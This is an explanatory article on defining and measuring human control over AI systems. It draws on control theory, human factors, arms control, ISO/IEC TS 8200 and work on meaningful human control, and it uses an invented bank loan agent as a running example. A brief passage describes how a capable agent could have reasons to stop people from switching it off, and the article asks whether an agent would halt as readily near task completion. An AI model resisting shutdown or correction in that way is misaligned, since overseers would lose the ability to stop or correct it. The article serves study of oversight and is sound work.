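# Controllability of AI systems: defining, measuring and assessing the degree of human control

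## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Controllability is the property of a system that lets a person or other outside agent intervene in how it works. An AI system is controllable to the extent that people can direct, correct or stop it. Regulators, buyers and the organisations that run AI systems have to assess that extent to decide whether documented controls would work when needed.

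The question of human control is older than AI. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to the Industrial Revolution, when people operated machines directly through valves and switches. By the middle of the twentieth century, engineers were writing a machine's logic in advance while operators watched it run. From the 1980s, devices such as adaptive cruise control made small decisions within fixed rules. Throughout this history, people could still read the rules and overrule the machine. Machine learning made both harder, because a system that derives its decisions from data is often opaque and may act faster than a person can react.

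Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle loan applications. (The bank and all its figures are invented.) The agent gathers payslips, account statements and credit records, then recommends approving or refusing the loan. A loan officer signs off each decision, about 60 a day. A manager can stop the agent or change its rules, such as the highest debt it may accept relative to income. The officer and the manager are controllers, the people who exercise control. The sign-off box, the rule settings and the stop button are control points, the parts of the interface that controllers use to exercise control.

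### System, model, agent and loop

The EU AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). A model is the trained component of such a system. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. At the bank, the system includes the model, its access to customer files, the rule settings and the officer's screen.

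The difference matters because different people have access to different control points. A bank that rents its model can change the system's rules and redesign the screen, but it cannot retrain the model. Regulators therefore want to give model providers and system providers separate duties, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) tries to fix the definitions they would need to do so. Even the word "model" is a poor fit, because it used to mean a representation of something in the world, and it is hard to say what a large language model represents.

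"Agent" is an even looser term. It usually means a system that can plan, reason and use tools to carry out real tasks, as it does in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The European Commission notes that the term has no legal definition, but that the rules for systems and models still apply to agents.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to operate without human supervision, and it comes in degrees. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how involved people are in their actions, and its labels have since spread to other systems. With a human "in the loop", the machine acts only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. The loan officer is in the loop, because no decision leaves the bank without a signature, and the manager is on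 the loop. If the bank let the agent refuse small loans by itself, nobody would be in the loop for those refusals.

These labels need care. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) points out that "autonomous weapon system" in the Pentagon's 2012 directive also covers weapons that a human supervises. Human oversight means watching a system and intervening when needed, and a person can be in the loop for years without doing either.

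### What each field counts as control

The word "controllability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time. There is a simple test for linear systems, in which the state *x*, a list of *n* numbers, changes at each step according to *x*(t+1) = *Ax*(t) + *Bu*(t), where *u* is the input. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes without input, and *B* describes how the input changes it. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, meaning that the input's immediate and delayed effects together can move the state in every direction.

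Suppose two rooms share one heating and cooling unit, which stands in the first room. The state is the difference between each room's temperature and the outdoor temperature, and each room keeps 80% of its difference from one hour to the next. If no heat crosses the wall, the two columns of the test matrix are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), so the rank is one and the unit cannot affect the second room. If a tenth of each room's difference passes through the wall, the second column becomes (0.8, 0.1). The rank rises to two, and the unit can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures.

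So one control point can be enough if its effects reach the rest of the system. But Kalman's definition requires only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists, not that anyone knows the sequence or that a person is involved at all.

Human factors, the study of people working with machines, starts with the person operating the machine. Its classic text on automation is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, mainly about process plants. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation then makes those remaining tasks harder.

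Operators who monitor a process instead of controlling it lose skill, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over, just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also lose knowledge of the current situation. In manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

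Bainbridge also drew on experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that an operator who must check the computer has "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer for deciding better than the operator. When the computer is faster and weighs more factors, a person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

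The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching displays, so it shouldn't be applied to a loan officer, whose work is reading files. But the underlying problem is the same. If nearly all of the 60 recommendations are sound, the officer gets little practice at catching a bad one and has less and less reason to look. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, expects autonomous AI to bring back the same problems, including lost skills and operators who no longer know what the system is doing.

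Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the control room. She wrote that shutdown should be automatic where it is cheap and simple. Where a failure would be too fast for any human to handle and no reliable automatic response exists, the plant should not be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes the argument further by treating the variability of human performance, which designers like to suppress, as an asset that their own solutions depend on.

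Arms control arrived at the subject through a promise. British ministers had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control, while a doctrine note from their own defence ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a British campaign group replied that some human always sets a weapon's parameters and that this is not enough. It called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack: the operator needs adequate information and must take a positive action to begin the attack, and those responsible must answer for the outcome. (Liu and Xu credit the concept in one place to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, citing their work of 2018, and in another to Article 36. The dates favour Article 36.)

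That November the group gave diplomats in Geneva the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop but controls nothing. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) also described a subtler case, in which a shell searches an area for heat signatures like those of combat vehicles and strikes the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander has no say in what the shell hits once it is fired. Any control comes beforehand, from keeping the search area small and the time short. The bank's manager does something similar by capping the size of loan the agent may handle.

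Diplomats have argued over the phrase ever since, partly because people often don't specify what is to be controlled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), listed weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks as possibilities. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the government experts' draft as of December 2025, uses the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures include timely deactivation and a bar on systems significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

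AI safety researchers added the worry that a system might resist control, which other fields had little reason to consider, since a room, for example, cannot disable its heater. A capable agent will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off, so a good enough planner has a reason to keep people away from the switch, whatever its goal is. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues gave the name "corrigibility" to the property they wanted, which is that a system cooperates when its operators try to correct it or shut it down, despite such reasons to resist. On this view, the off switch must work, and the system must not interfere with the switch or with the people who might use it.

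Lawyers look for duties and the people who hold them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those assigned to do so must be able to override the output or halt the system.

### One agent, several verdicts

One Monday the bank's agent starts reading weekly payslips as monthly ones and recommends refusing loans to people who could easily afford them. The stop button works, and in 40 tests it halted the agent within two seconds every time. But after months of sound recommendations, the loan officer now signs them without opening the documents. The only manager with authority to press the button left in the spring, and the bank never named a successor.

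The engineer considers this agent controllable and cites the test record as proof. The human-factors specialist thinks the operator will not notice the error. The arms control specialist sees the same problem with the signature as with the fire button, and the lawyer cannot find anyone the bank has authorised to act. The safety researcher might accept the 40 tests, or might ask whether the agent would halt as readily when it was close to finishing a task. None of them is wrong about the facts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats two of these concerns, interruptibility and human oversight, as separate principles for AI agents.

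Controllability is often confused with alignment, explainability and safety. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it, and a well-aligned agent could still be impossible to stop. Explainability is people's ability to understand why a system produced an output. People can halt an agent they don't understand, but they will struggle to tell when they should. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, and a perfectly controllable agent can still do a lot of harm if its controller is careless.

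Some definitions of control also require good conduct. Tsamados et al. (2024) define "operational human control" as the decisions and actions by which operators ensure that AI systems in use perform well and are safe, ethical and lawful. This is a reasonable description of an operator's job, but as a measure of control it would imply that a bank with full command of its agent lacked control if it used the agent to break the law. An assessor needs to be able to conclude that the bank was in control and behaved badly.

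### The order of an assessment

Tests of the machine come before tests of the people, because timing an officer's reaction is of little use if the button is disconnected. The bank would proceed as follows.

1. Choose a definition of control and write down a control claim, a testable statement of who can bring about what in which system, under what conditions, how reliably and how fast. "The manager can halt all new recommendations within one minute during working hours" is most of one.
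2. Measure steering. When the manager tightens the debt rule, do the recommendations shift by the amount the manager wanted?
3. Test stopping, including halfway through an application.
4. Measure how much the officer's sign-off changes the outcome, compared with the agent's recommendations alone.
5. Slip faulty recommendations in among the sound ones and record whether the officer notices, and how soon.
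6. Find out who may overrule or stop the agent, and whether the bank could carry on lending without it.
7. Look past the single bank. If most lenders rely on the same model, each may control its own agent while nobody controls the credit market.
8. Combine the results, without letting 40 good button tests make up for an officer who has stopped reading.

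## Choosing a definition of control and stating what is to be assessed

Testing the bank's stop button and watching its loan officer at work both measure control, but under different definitions. The bank should choose a definition before it tests anything, or it will be tempted to pick one whose test it has already passed. An international standard is the easiest place to start, because an engineer can turn it into a list of checks.

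### Showing a state and changing it

In April 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. It sets two conditions for a controllable system. The system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

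A state here is a stage of operation. ISO/IEC recommends that every state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people (in a log, for example), and be reached through defined operations. Suppose the bank's agent has four states (an invented number, like all the bank's figures): gathering documents, waiting for the applicant, recommendation ready, and halted. An assessor would check that the manager's screen shows the true state, then try each permitted instruction in each state and record the resulting state. Three instructions (halt, resume and change a rule) would require twelve trials.

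Kalman's definition of controllability does not require observability, a separate property in control theory that means someone can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Full observability is hard to achieve with a neural network. ISO/IEC acknowledges that nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so there may always be states that nobody has identified. In the case of the misread payslips, for example, the screen correctly showed "recommendation ready", but there was no state called "misreading income" for anyone to notice.

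In the specification, a control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The "span of control" is the set of control points needed for a particular purpose. The manager needs only the button to stop the agent, but whoever repairs the payslip error also needs the rule settings and access to the pending files.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, perhaps with a confirmation. At the bank, the old manager released them in the spring, but nobody took them over. The agent carried on as before because a transfer does not in itself change what the system does.

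The cost of control covers the resources a controller spends and the effects on everyone else. If the manager halts the agent for an afternoon, staff have to process files by hand and applicants have to wait. Some applicants may lose the house they wanted to buy. Some side effects are irreversible, such as a refusal letter that has already reached the applicant. An assessment should include cost because a manager who expects a halt to have a high cost will put it off.

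An "out of control" state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or cannot execute them. The cause might be a lost connection, a defect, a shortage of computing resources or a security problem. By this definition, an agent that misreads payslips but still responds to the stop button is not out of control. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit system that wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. ISO/IEC says that this failure to work as specified does not make the system's state unsafe. That conclusion is open to question, because the specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences, and the applicant presumably did not want to be turned down. So the bank has to decide whose unwanted consequences count before it can classify the agent's states as safe or unsafe.

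The specification covers the machine well but gives little detail about the people controlling it. It defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent", so a second program could do all the controlling. The word "authorised" does at least expose the bank's missing manager. But the bank's agent could meet both conditions even if the loan officer signed everything without reading it, and ISO/IEC describes controllability only as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

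### Control that responds to reasons

Philosophers have tried to say what else is needed before anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may know they ought to help a person in trouble outside and still be unable to go out, because the process that produces their action does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of this process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

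Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Testing for tracking therefore means asking what the system would do if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but turned out to be detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

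Suppose an applicant earns £700 a week, or about £3,030 a month, and would have to pay £900 a month towards debts. That is about 30% of income, below the manager's limit of 40%. An agent that mistakes the £700 for monthly income calculates 129% and recommends refusal. It has followed the manager's rule exactly and would meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions, but it has not tracked the reason for the rule, which was to keep people from borrowing more than they can afford.

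An assessor can test tracking with pairs of files that differ in one respect. If the same income arrives weekly in one file and monthly in the other, the recommendation should not change. If the income halves but the payslip's layout stays the same, a borderline approval should become a refusal.

The relevant reasons may come from designers, managers or lawmakers rather than the operator, so an agent that ignored an officer's instruction to reject applicants with foreign surnames could still be under meaningful human control. A system can also be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. People who disagree about which reasons are relevant will disagree about whether the system tracks them, so the bank should list the relevant reasons before it sees any results.

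Tracing concerns the people behind the system. Drivers who are too drunk to react cannot be responsible at the moment of the crash, but they were responsible earlier, when they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who failed to check beforehand whether the cockpit would allow the right response may be to blame for the result. If the pilot did check, but an engineer or inspector had done poor work, responsibility traces back to that person.

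*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) states the tracing condition more precisely. The system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects must be traceable to at least one person who designs or works with the system and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The loan officer knows what a refusal does to a family but not how the agent reads a payslip, while an engineer at the firm that supplies the model may understand only the payslip reading. The bank fails the condition unless at least one person understands both.

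To help designers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add four properties such a system should have. An assessor can look for each at the bank.

1. The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it ought to operate, as well as those in which it can, and it stays inside that domain. (A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.) The assessor would ask for the bank's written list of applications that the agent must leave alone, then submit a few of them.
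2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A dangerous mismatch arises in a car if the driver relies on the automation to steer while the automation relies on the driver. At the bank, the assessor would check that the agent and the officer mean the same thing by "income".
3. People have the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. The loan officer has the authority to refuse any signature. But 60 files in an eight-hour day (invented figures again) leave eight minutes for each, which may not be enough to find an error.
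4. Links connect the machine's actions to human decisions in both directions. People who make a morally significant decision know that they are responsible for what the machine then does with it, and anyone looking back from an outcome can find the decisions behind it. The assessor could draw ten old refusals at random and try to find out who set the rule behind each one.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the machine's recommendations, a position very close to the loan officer's. They consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context, so an assessor can draw good questions from the properties but not a fixed threshold for passing.

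Reasons also often fail to settle a choice, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would not decide the matter. A loan to a self-employed applicant with a rising but irregular income might be a similar case. The "what if" test then has no right answer, and an agent that always gives an answer is making a choice that no human has made. Kozlovski examines three proposals for how a system should track reasons, finds that none deals with this problem, and leaves the solution to later work. Until there is one, the bank could have several officers judge the same files independently and check that the agent refers the files they disagree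 on to a person.

Kozlovski also discusses Herbert, an HR executive who rejects a candidate on the recommendation of an opaque system, not knowing that it is biased. Herbert cannot explain the rejection and is only "a messenger delivering the system's verdict". The loan officer is in a better position, because they could spot the error by glancing at the payslip, without understanding the model. The officer lacks time or attention, which the bank could fix much more easily than it could make a neural network transparent.

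### Control as reaching one's own goals

The ISO/IEC and philosophical definitions both concern how people relate to a particular machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry.

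The qualifications in this definition exclude goals that nobody can plausibly aim for, such as faster-than-light travel. They also exclude outcomes that people may achieve but not reliably, such as winning the lottery, and reliable outcomes that would occur whatever people did, such as the sun rising.

Chin and colleagues list four things that a controller needs. The controller must be able to set and change goals. It must have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Its means of intervention must be varied enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, which is known in cybernetics as requisite variety. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. At the bank, all of these can fail even if the stop button works. The loop is broken if nobody counts complaints from weekly-paid applicants. An officer who can only sign or decline to sign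 has no way to correct a wrong income figure. If the bank pays officers per finished file, their goal conflicts with careful lending.

On this definition, people can be in control without commanding the AI. If the agent ignored every instruction, the bank would still be in control because it could discard the agent's recommendations and go back to deciding by hand. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. Chin and colleagues apply the same definition to individuals, organisations and humanity as a whole.

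The definition is too broad, though, for an assessor examining a single agent. If a recession pushes up defaults, the bank misses its lending goals even though the agent has obeyed every instruction. Chin and colleagues also let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on the people who set the goals, so a bank could score well by setting low goals. The definition is more useful for checking whether a test has a sensible target. If the agent halts on command but the refusals already in its queue still go out, a test of the stop button would pass even though the manager has not achieved what the halt was for.

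### The argument that full control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control very capable AI. The argument depends on distinguishing four kinds of control, which Yampolskiy illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
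- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It drives to the gym, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The distinction is useful whether or not the argument holds. If the bank's manager types "stop refusing people on weekly pay", an agent under explicit control approves all of them. Under implicit control it might hold their applications for review, and under aligned control it might look for the fault and find the payslips. An assessor can't decide which of these responses passes without first stating which kind of control the bank wants.

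Yampolskiy then argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control. Yampolskiy's counterexample to explicit control is the order "Disobey!", which leaves the AI disobeying whether or not it follows the order. Under delegated control, people give no orders, so they control nothing. They are also unsafe, because a superior adviser would have different values and end up imposing those values on them. Implicit and aligned control fall in between and trade some safety for some control.

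The paradox applies to anything that takes orders, including a human clerk, and shows only that no system can obey every order a controller might give. Yampolskiy is right that "Disobey!" differs from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which is merely impossible to carry out. But the manager cannot give either order with a stop button or a debt limit, and does not need to.

The case against delegated control is partly sound. If people no longer give any orders, they are not in control, however well things turn out. But Yampolskiy also assumes that an adviser who shared our values would be of little use. Such an adviser could still know far more than we do about how to get what we want, as a doctor does when treating a patient who wants to get well.

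Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, and relies instead on impossibility results from other fields. One of them concerns regulators that respond only to error, such as thermostats. A thermostat can never hold the temperature perfectly, because without any error it would have no information to act on, but it can still keep a house warm.

Yampolskiy's argument as a whole has the same gap. It requires 100% certainty and concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy chose that case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. But an impossibility result for the worst case does not extend to the easier ones, because a method that fails on the hardest case can still work on all the others. Yampolskiy accepts this and grants that people can fully control a simple program for playing noughts and crosses. He also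 says that giving up some capability in return for some control could produce a very beneficial system with only limited risk.

Yampolskiy thinks that partial control will usually be insufficient, and that where the survival of humanity is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". If a stop mechanism works 99% of the time and people need it 100 times, there is a 63% chance that it will fail at least once (assuming that the attempts are independent). A lender could accept that risk, because a failure would mean some wrong refusals that it could later correct, but the risk would be unacceptable if a single failure were fatal. This doesn't make measuring partial control pointless, but the required reliability must rise with the harm a failure could do. Yampolskiy also expects control to shrink as capability grows, which gives the bank a reason to repeat its tests whenever the supplier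 upgrades the model.

### How much control is worth having

The car that stops dead on the motorway is also an example of control that makes things worse, and *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) uses it to question the assumption that more control over AI is always better. Nyholm's main concern is ethical. People admire self-control and condemn control over other people, and in both cases not only because of its consequences. A robot that looks and behaves like a human being can represent a person even if it has no mind, so complete control over it would symbolise control over a person, which is wrong. But giving up control of the robot could be unsafe. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma, and suggests that people avoid building humanoid robots unless they have a very strong reason.

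Chin and colleagues cite Vacek's 2023 reply that the desirable form of control is limited yet considerable. There is a good case for this, because complete control over every detail of a system's behavior would remove most of the benefit of its autonomy. Controlling another person is not always wrong either. Employers direct their staff and teachers direct their pupils, which is acceptable as long as it stays within the role. An employer may check an employee's work but should not interfere with the employee's religion. It is still an open question whether control over a humanoid robot is more like an employer's control or a jealous partner's.

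The dilemma doesn't arise at the bank, because the loan agent has no human form and Nyholm accepts that control over AI systems that are purely tools is typically good. The point about limits still applies, because an officer who redid every application from scratch would have almost complete control over the outcome, but the bank would have no use for the agent. The purpose has to be stated first, and the assessor should then find out whether the bank has enough control for it.

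### Writing the control claim

A control claim has six parts: a controller, a system, a target, conditions, a level of reliability and a time. The two conditions in ISO/IEC's definition help the assessor specify the system and the target, because the target has to be a state that someone can observe and bring about. Tracking and tracing help the assessor choose a target that matters and a controller who understands it.

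Nyholm adds that control can be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in bad weather and when tired, while a poor driver may keep it only in good conditions. A claim about control therefore has to state the conditions under which it holds. Nyholm also separates several aspects of control, including understanding, monitoring, intervening and stopping, and notes that different people may have different ones. At the bank, the officer monitors and the manager intervenes, so each person's control needs a separate claim. All the figures in these two are invented.

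| Part of the claim | Loan officer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Any officer on duty with no more than 60 files that day | The lending manager or a named deputy |
| System | The agent, the officer's screen and the sign-off box | The agent, its queue of recommendations and the stop button |
| Target | A recommendation that the documents in the file contradict does not become a decision | The agent issues no new recommendations and releases none from the queue |
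| Conditions | A normal working day; the officer doesn't know which files are tests | Working hours, light and heavy load, including halfway through an application |
| Reliability | At least 90 of every 100 such files | At least 99 of every 100 attempts |
| Time | Before the decision letter goes out | Within one minute of the decision to stop |

The officer's target covers only errors that the documents reveal. It excludes applications on which reasonable officers would disagree, where nobody could say whether the officer had caught a mistake. It also excludes faults that an officer could find only by studying the model. If the bank wants protection against those faults, it needs another claim with a different controller.

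The manager's target includes the queue, because a halt that let queued refusals go out would not achieve what the manager wanted. Reaching the target can be harder to define for a system that produces free text. The mathematics of controllable sets is one way to define it exactly.

The time means little unless the bank states when timing starts. The engineer's two seconds ran from the press of the button, while the manager's minute runs from the decision to stop and so includes finding the button and logging in. If timing started with the first misread payslip, the total might be several weeks, most of which would pass before anyone told the manager. The bank should measure that delay too, but as part of a separate claim about noticing errors.

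Reliability can be a number, as in Chin and colleagues' example of equipment that should be within its operating conditions 95% of the time. It can also be a phrase such as "except in extraordinary circumstances", but then the bank must list those circumstances under the conditions, or it could excuse any failure afterwards. A number also determines how many tests the bank has to run. The agent halted in all 40 of the engineer's tests, but an agent with a true reliability of only 93% would still do so about one time in twenty. To support a figure of 99% with the usual 95% confidence, the bank would need 299 tests without a failure, under the conditions that the claim describes.

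The bank can settle one part of the manager's claim without tests. It has no lending manager and no named deputy, so the claim is currently false.

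## Measuring how far an AI system can be steered

Suppose the bank's manager asks the agent to lower the debt limit from 40% of income to 35%. The agent may be able to apply any limit between 25% and 50% but still keep applying 40%. So an assessor has to measure both which outputs the manager could get from the agent and how closely the output follows the request.

### Why the rank test does not carry over

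For a linear system, a little algebra finds the inputs that Kalman's rank test promises. In the example of the two connected rooms with one heating and cooling unit in the first, the state after two hours is

*x*(2) = *A*²*x*(0) + *AB* *u*(0) + *B* *u*(1)

with *B* = (1, 0) and *AB* = (0.8, 0.1). Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, and the second room should end one degree warmer while the first ends where it began. Only the first hour's heat has time to cross the wall, and a tenth of it arrives, so *u*(0) must be 10 degrees. That leaves the first room 8 degrees too warm, so *u*(1) must be −8.

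To warm the second room by five degrees, the unit would have to heat by 50 degrees and then cool by 40. The system still passes the rank test, because the test doesn't limit the size of the inputs. So even for two rooms, an assessor has to specify which inputs the controller may use.

A language model is much further from Kalman's setting. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as four nested processes. The innermost process mixes information across tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. The second repeats this mixing layer after layer, the third runs all the layers again for each new token, and the outermost is the exchange with a user, whose answer to each finished reply starts another round. Each process has its own state and pace.

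The rank test does not work here for several reasons. The model is strongly nonlinear, so an input that works from one starting point may do nothing from another. The state is also very large. If a loan file takes up 2,000 tokens and the model represents each with 4,000 numbers (round figures for illustration), the state at a single layer has 8 million entries, and Kalman's matrix would need 8 million rows and at least as many columns. The state also grows with every token the model generates, whereas Kalman's *n* is fixed. Finally, a bank that rents its model usually cannot see the weights.

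Amo Alonso and Pavone think it may be possible to steer a model without fully understanding it. Engineers never fully worked out how jet engines or chemical reactors behave, but they controlled them by measuring a few important quantities and correcting these through feedback while the machines ran. An assessor can similarly choose one measurable feature of the output and treat the rest of the model as a black box.

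### Reachable and controllable sets

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a test. Its only assumption about the model is that the measured feature has a bounded range. Apple released the method as open-source software.

Cheng and colleagues treat a dialogue as a control process. It starts from *x*(0), the text already given to the model. At each turn the user supplies an input *u*(t), and the model produces a new text *x*(t) that may depend on everything before it. A readout *h* maps that text to a measured value, *y*(t) = *h*(*x*(t)), such as its character count or a formality score between 0 and 1. The input could also be an intervention inside the model, but they concentrate on prompts.

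The reachable set contains the outputs that some permitted input can produce from one starting point:

*R*(*x*(0), *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some inputs *u*(0), …, *u*(*t*−1) in *U* give *h*(*x*(*t*)) = *y*}

Suppose a conversation opens with "Hi" and the user may ask for a sentence of any length from one to ten. If any of those requests produces a sentence of length five, then five is in the reachable set, even if the user asked for seven.

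The controllable set contains the outputs that the user can produce from every starting point. Because this requirement is strict, Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which contains the outputs that the user can produce from at least a share 1 − α of starting points. Their example has four starting points, and each of the lengths two, three, five and eight is reachable from exactly three of them. With α at 25%, all four lengths belong to the α-controllable set.

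Continuous scores need one more step because a model builds its text from a finite vocabulary, which leaves gaps between the scores it can produce. A request for a formality of exactly 0.333 could fail just because the model can't produce that exact score. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the scale into *N* bins and accept a result within a margin γ of the target. They also ignore any bin whose probability is below a threshold *p*.

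### How many runs the test needs

The sampling algorithm is short.

1. Draw a starting point at random.
2. Draw a permitted input at random, run the dialogue and record which bin the output falls in.
3. Repeat step 2 *m* times. The bins that came up are the estimated reachable set.
4. Repeat the whole procedure for *k* starting points, and keep only the bins that came up for all of them.

The number of runs per starting point follows from elementary probability. If a bin turns up with probability at least *p* on each run, the chance that *m* independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of missing at least one of *N* such bins is then at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this equal to δ_R, the tolerated chance of an incomplete reachable set, and solving for *m* gives

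*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ_R/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

The *N* is there because nobody can fill *N* bins with fewer than *N* runs.

For the starting points, consider a bin that belongs outside the α-controllable set because too few starting points can reach it. It survives *k* random starting points with a probability below (1 − α)^*k*. If ε is the tolerated amount of such error and δ_C the tolerated chance of exceeding it, the requirement is

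*k* ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

With ten bins, *p* = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0005, the first formula gives 193.1, so the tester needs 194 runs per starting point. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.01, the second gives 72.1, rounded up to 73 starting points, for a total of 14,162 runs. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^*k* = 0.99 × 0.9995^73, or about 95%.

The number of runs needed depends mostly on how rare an output the tester wants to catch. Catching bins that turn up once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 20 raises the number from 194 to 9,899. The bound is conservative, though, because it has to hold for any model. When Cheng and colleagues repeated a reachability estimate 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, about 40 runs were enough to meet a guarantee for which the bound required 104.

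Whenever α is above zero, the estimated set can leave out a bin that belongs in the α-controllable set, although they also state that it cannot. A bin that 95% of starting points can reach belongs in the set when α is 0.1, but the algorithm discards it as soon as it draws one of the other 5%, so the bin has only a 2.4% chance of remaining after 73 draws. In their example with the four openings, every length has one opening that cannot reach it, so the estimated set is empty once the algorithm has drawn all four. Although a bin that remains has strong support, a discarded one may still be reachable from nearly all starting points. The assessor can fix this without extra runs by reporting the share of starting points that reached each bin, which the existing runs already show.

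### Reachable, but not on request

In the main experiment, three small language models had to write a very short story with a requested formality score between 0 and 1. If a story missed the requested score, an automatic reply gave the requested and actual scores and asked for another attempt, for up to five turns. Without worked examples in the first prompt, none of the models covered the whole range, and all tended towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

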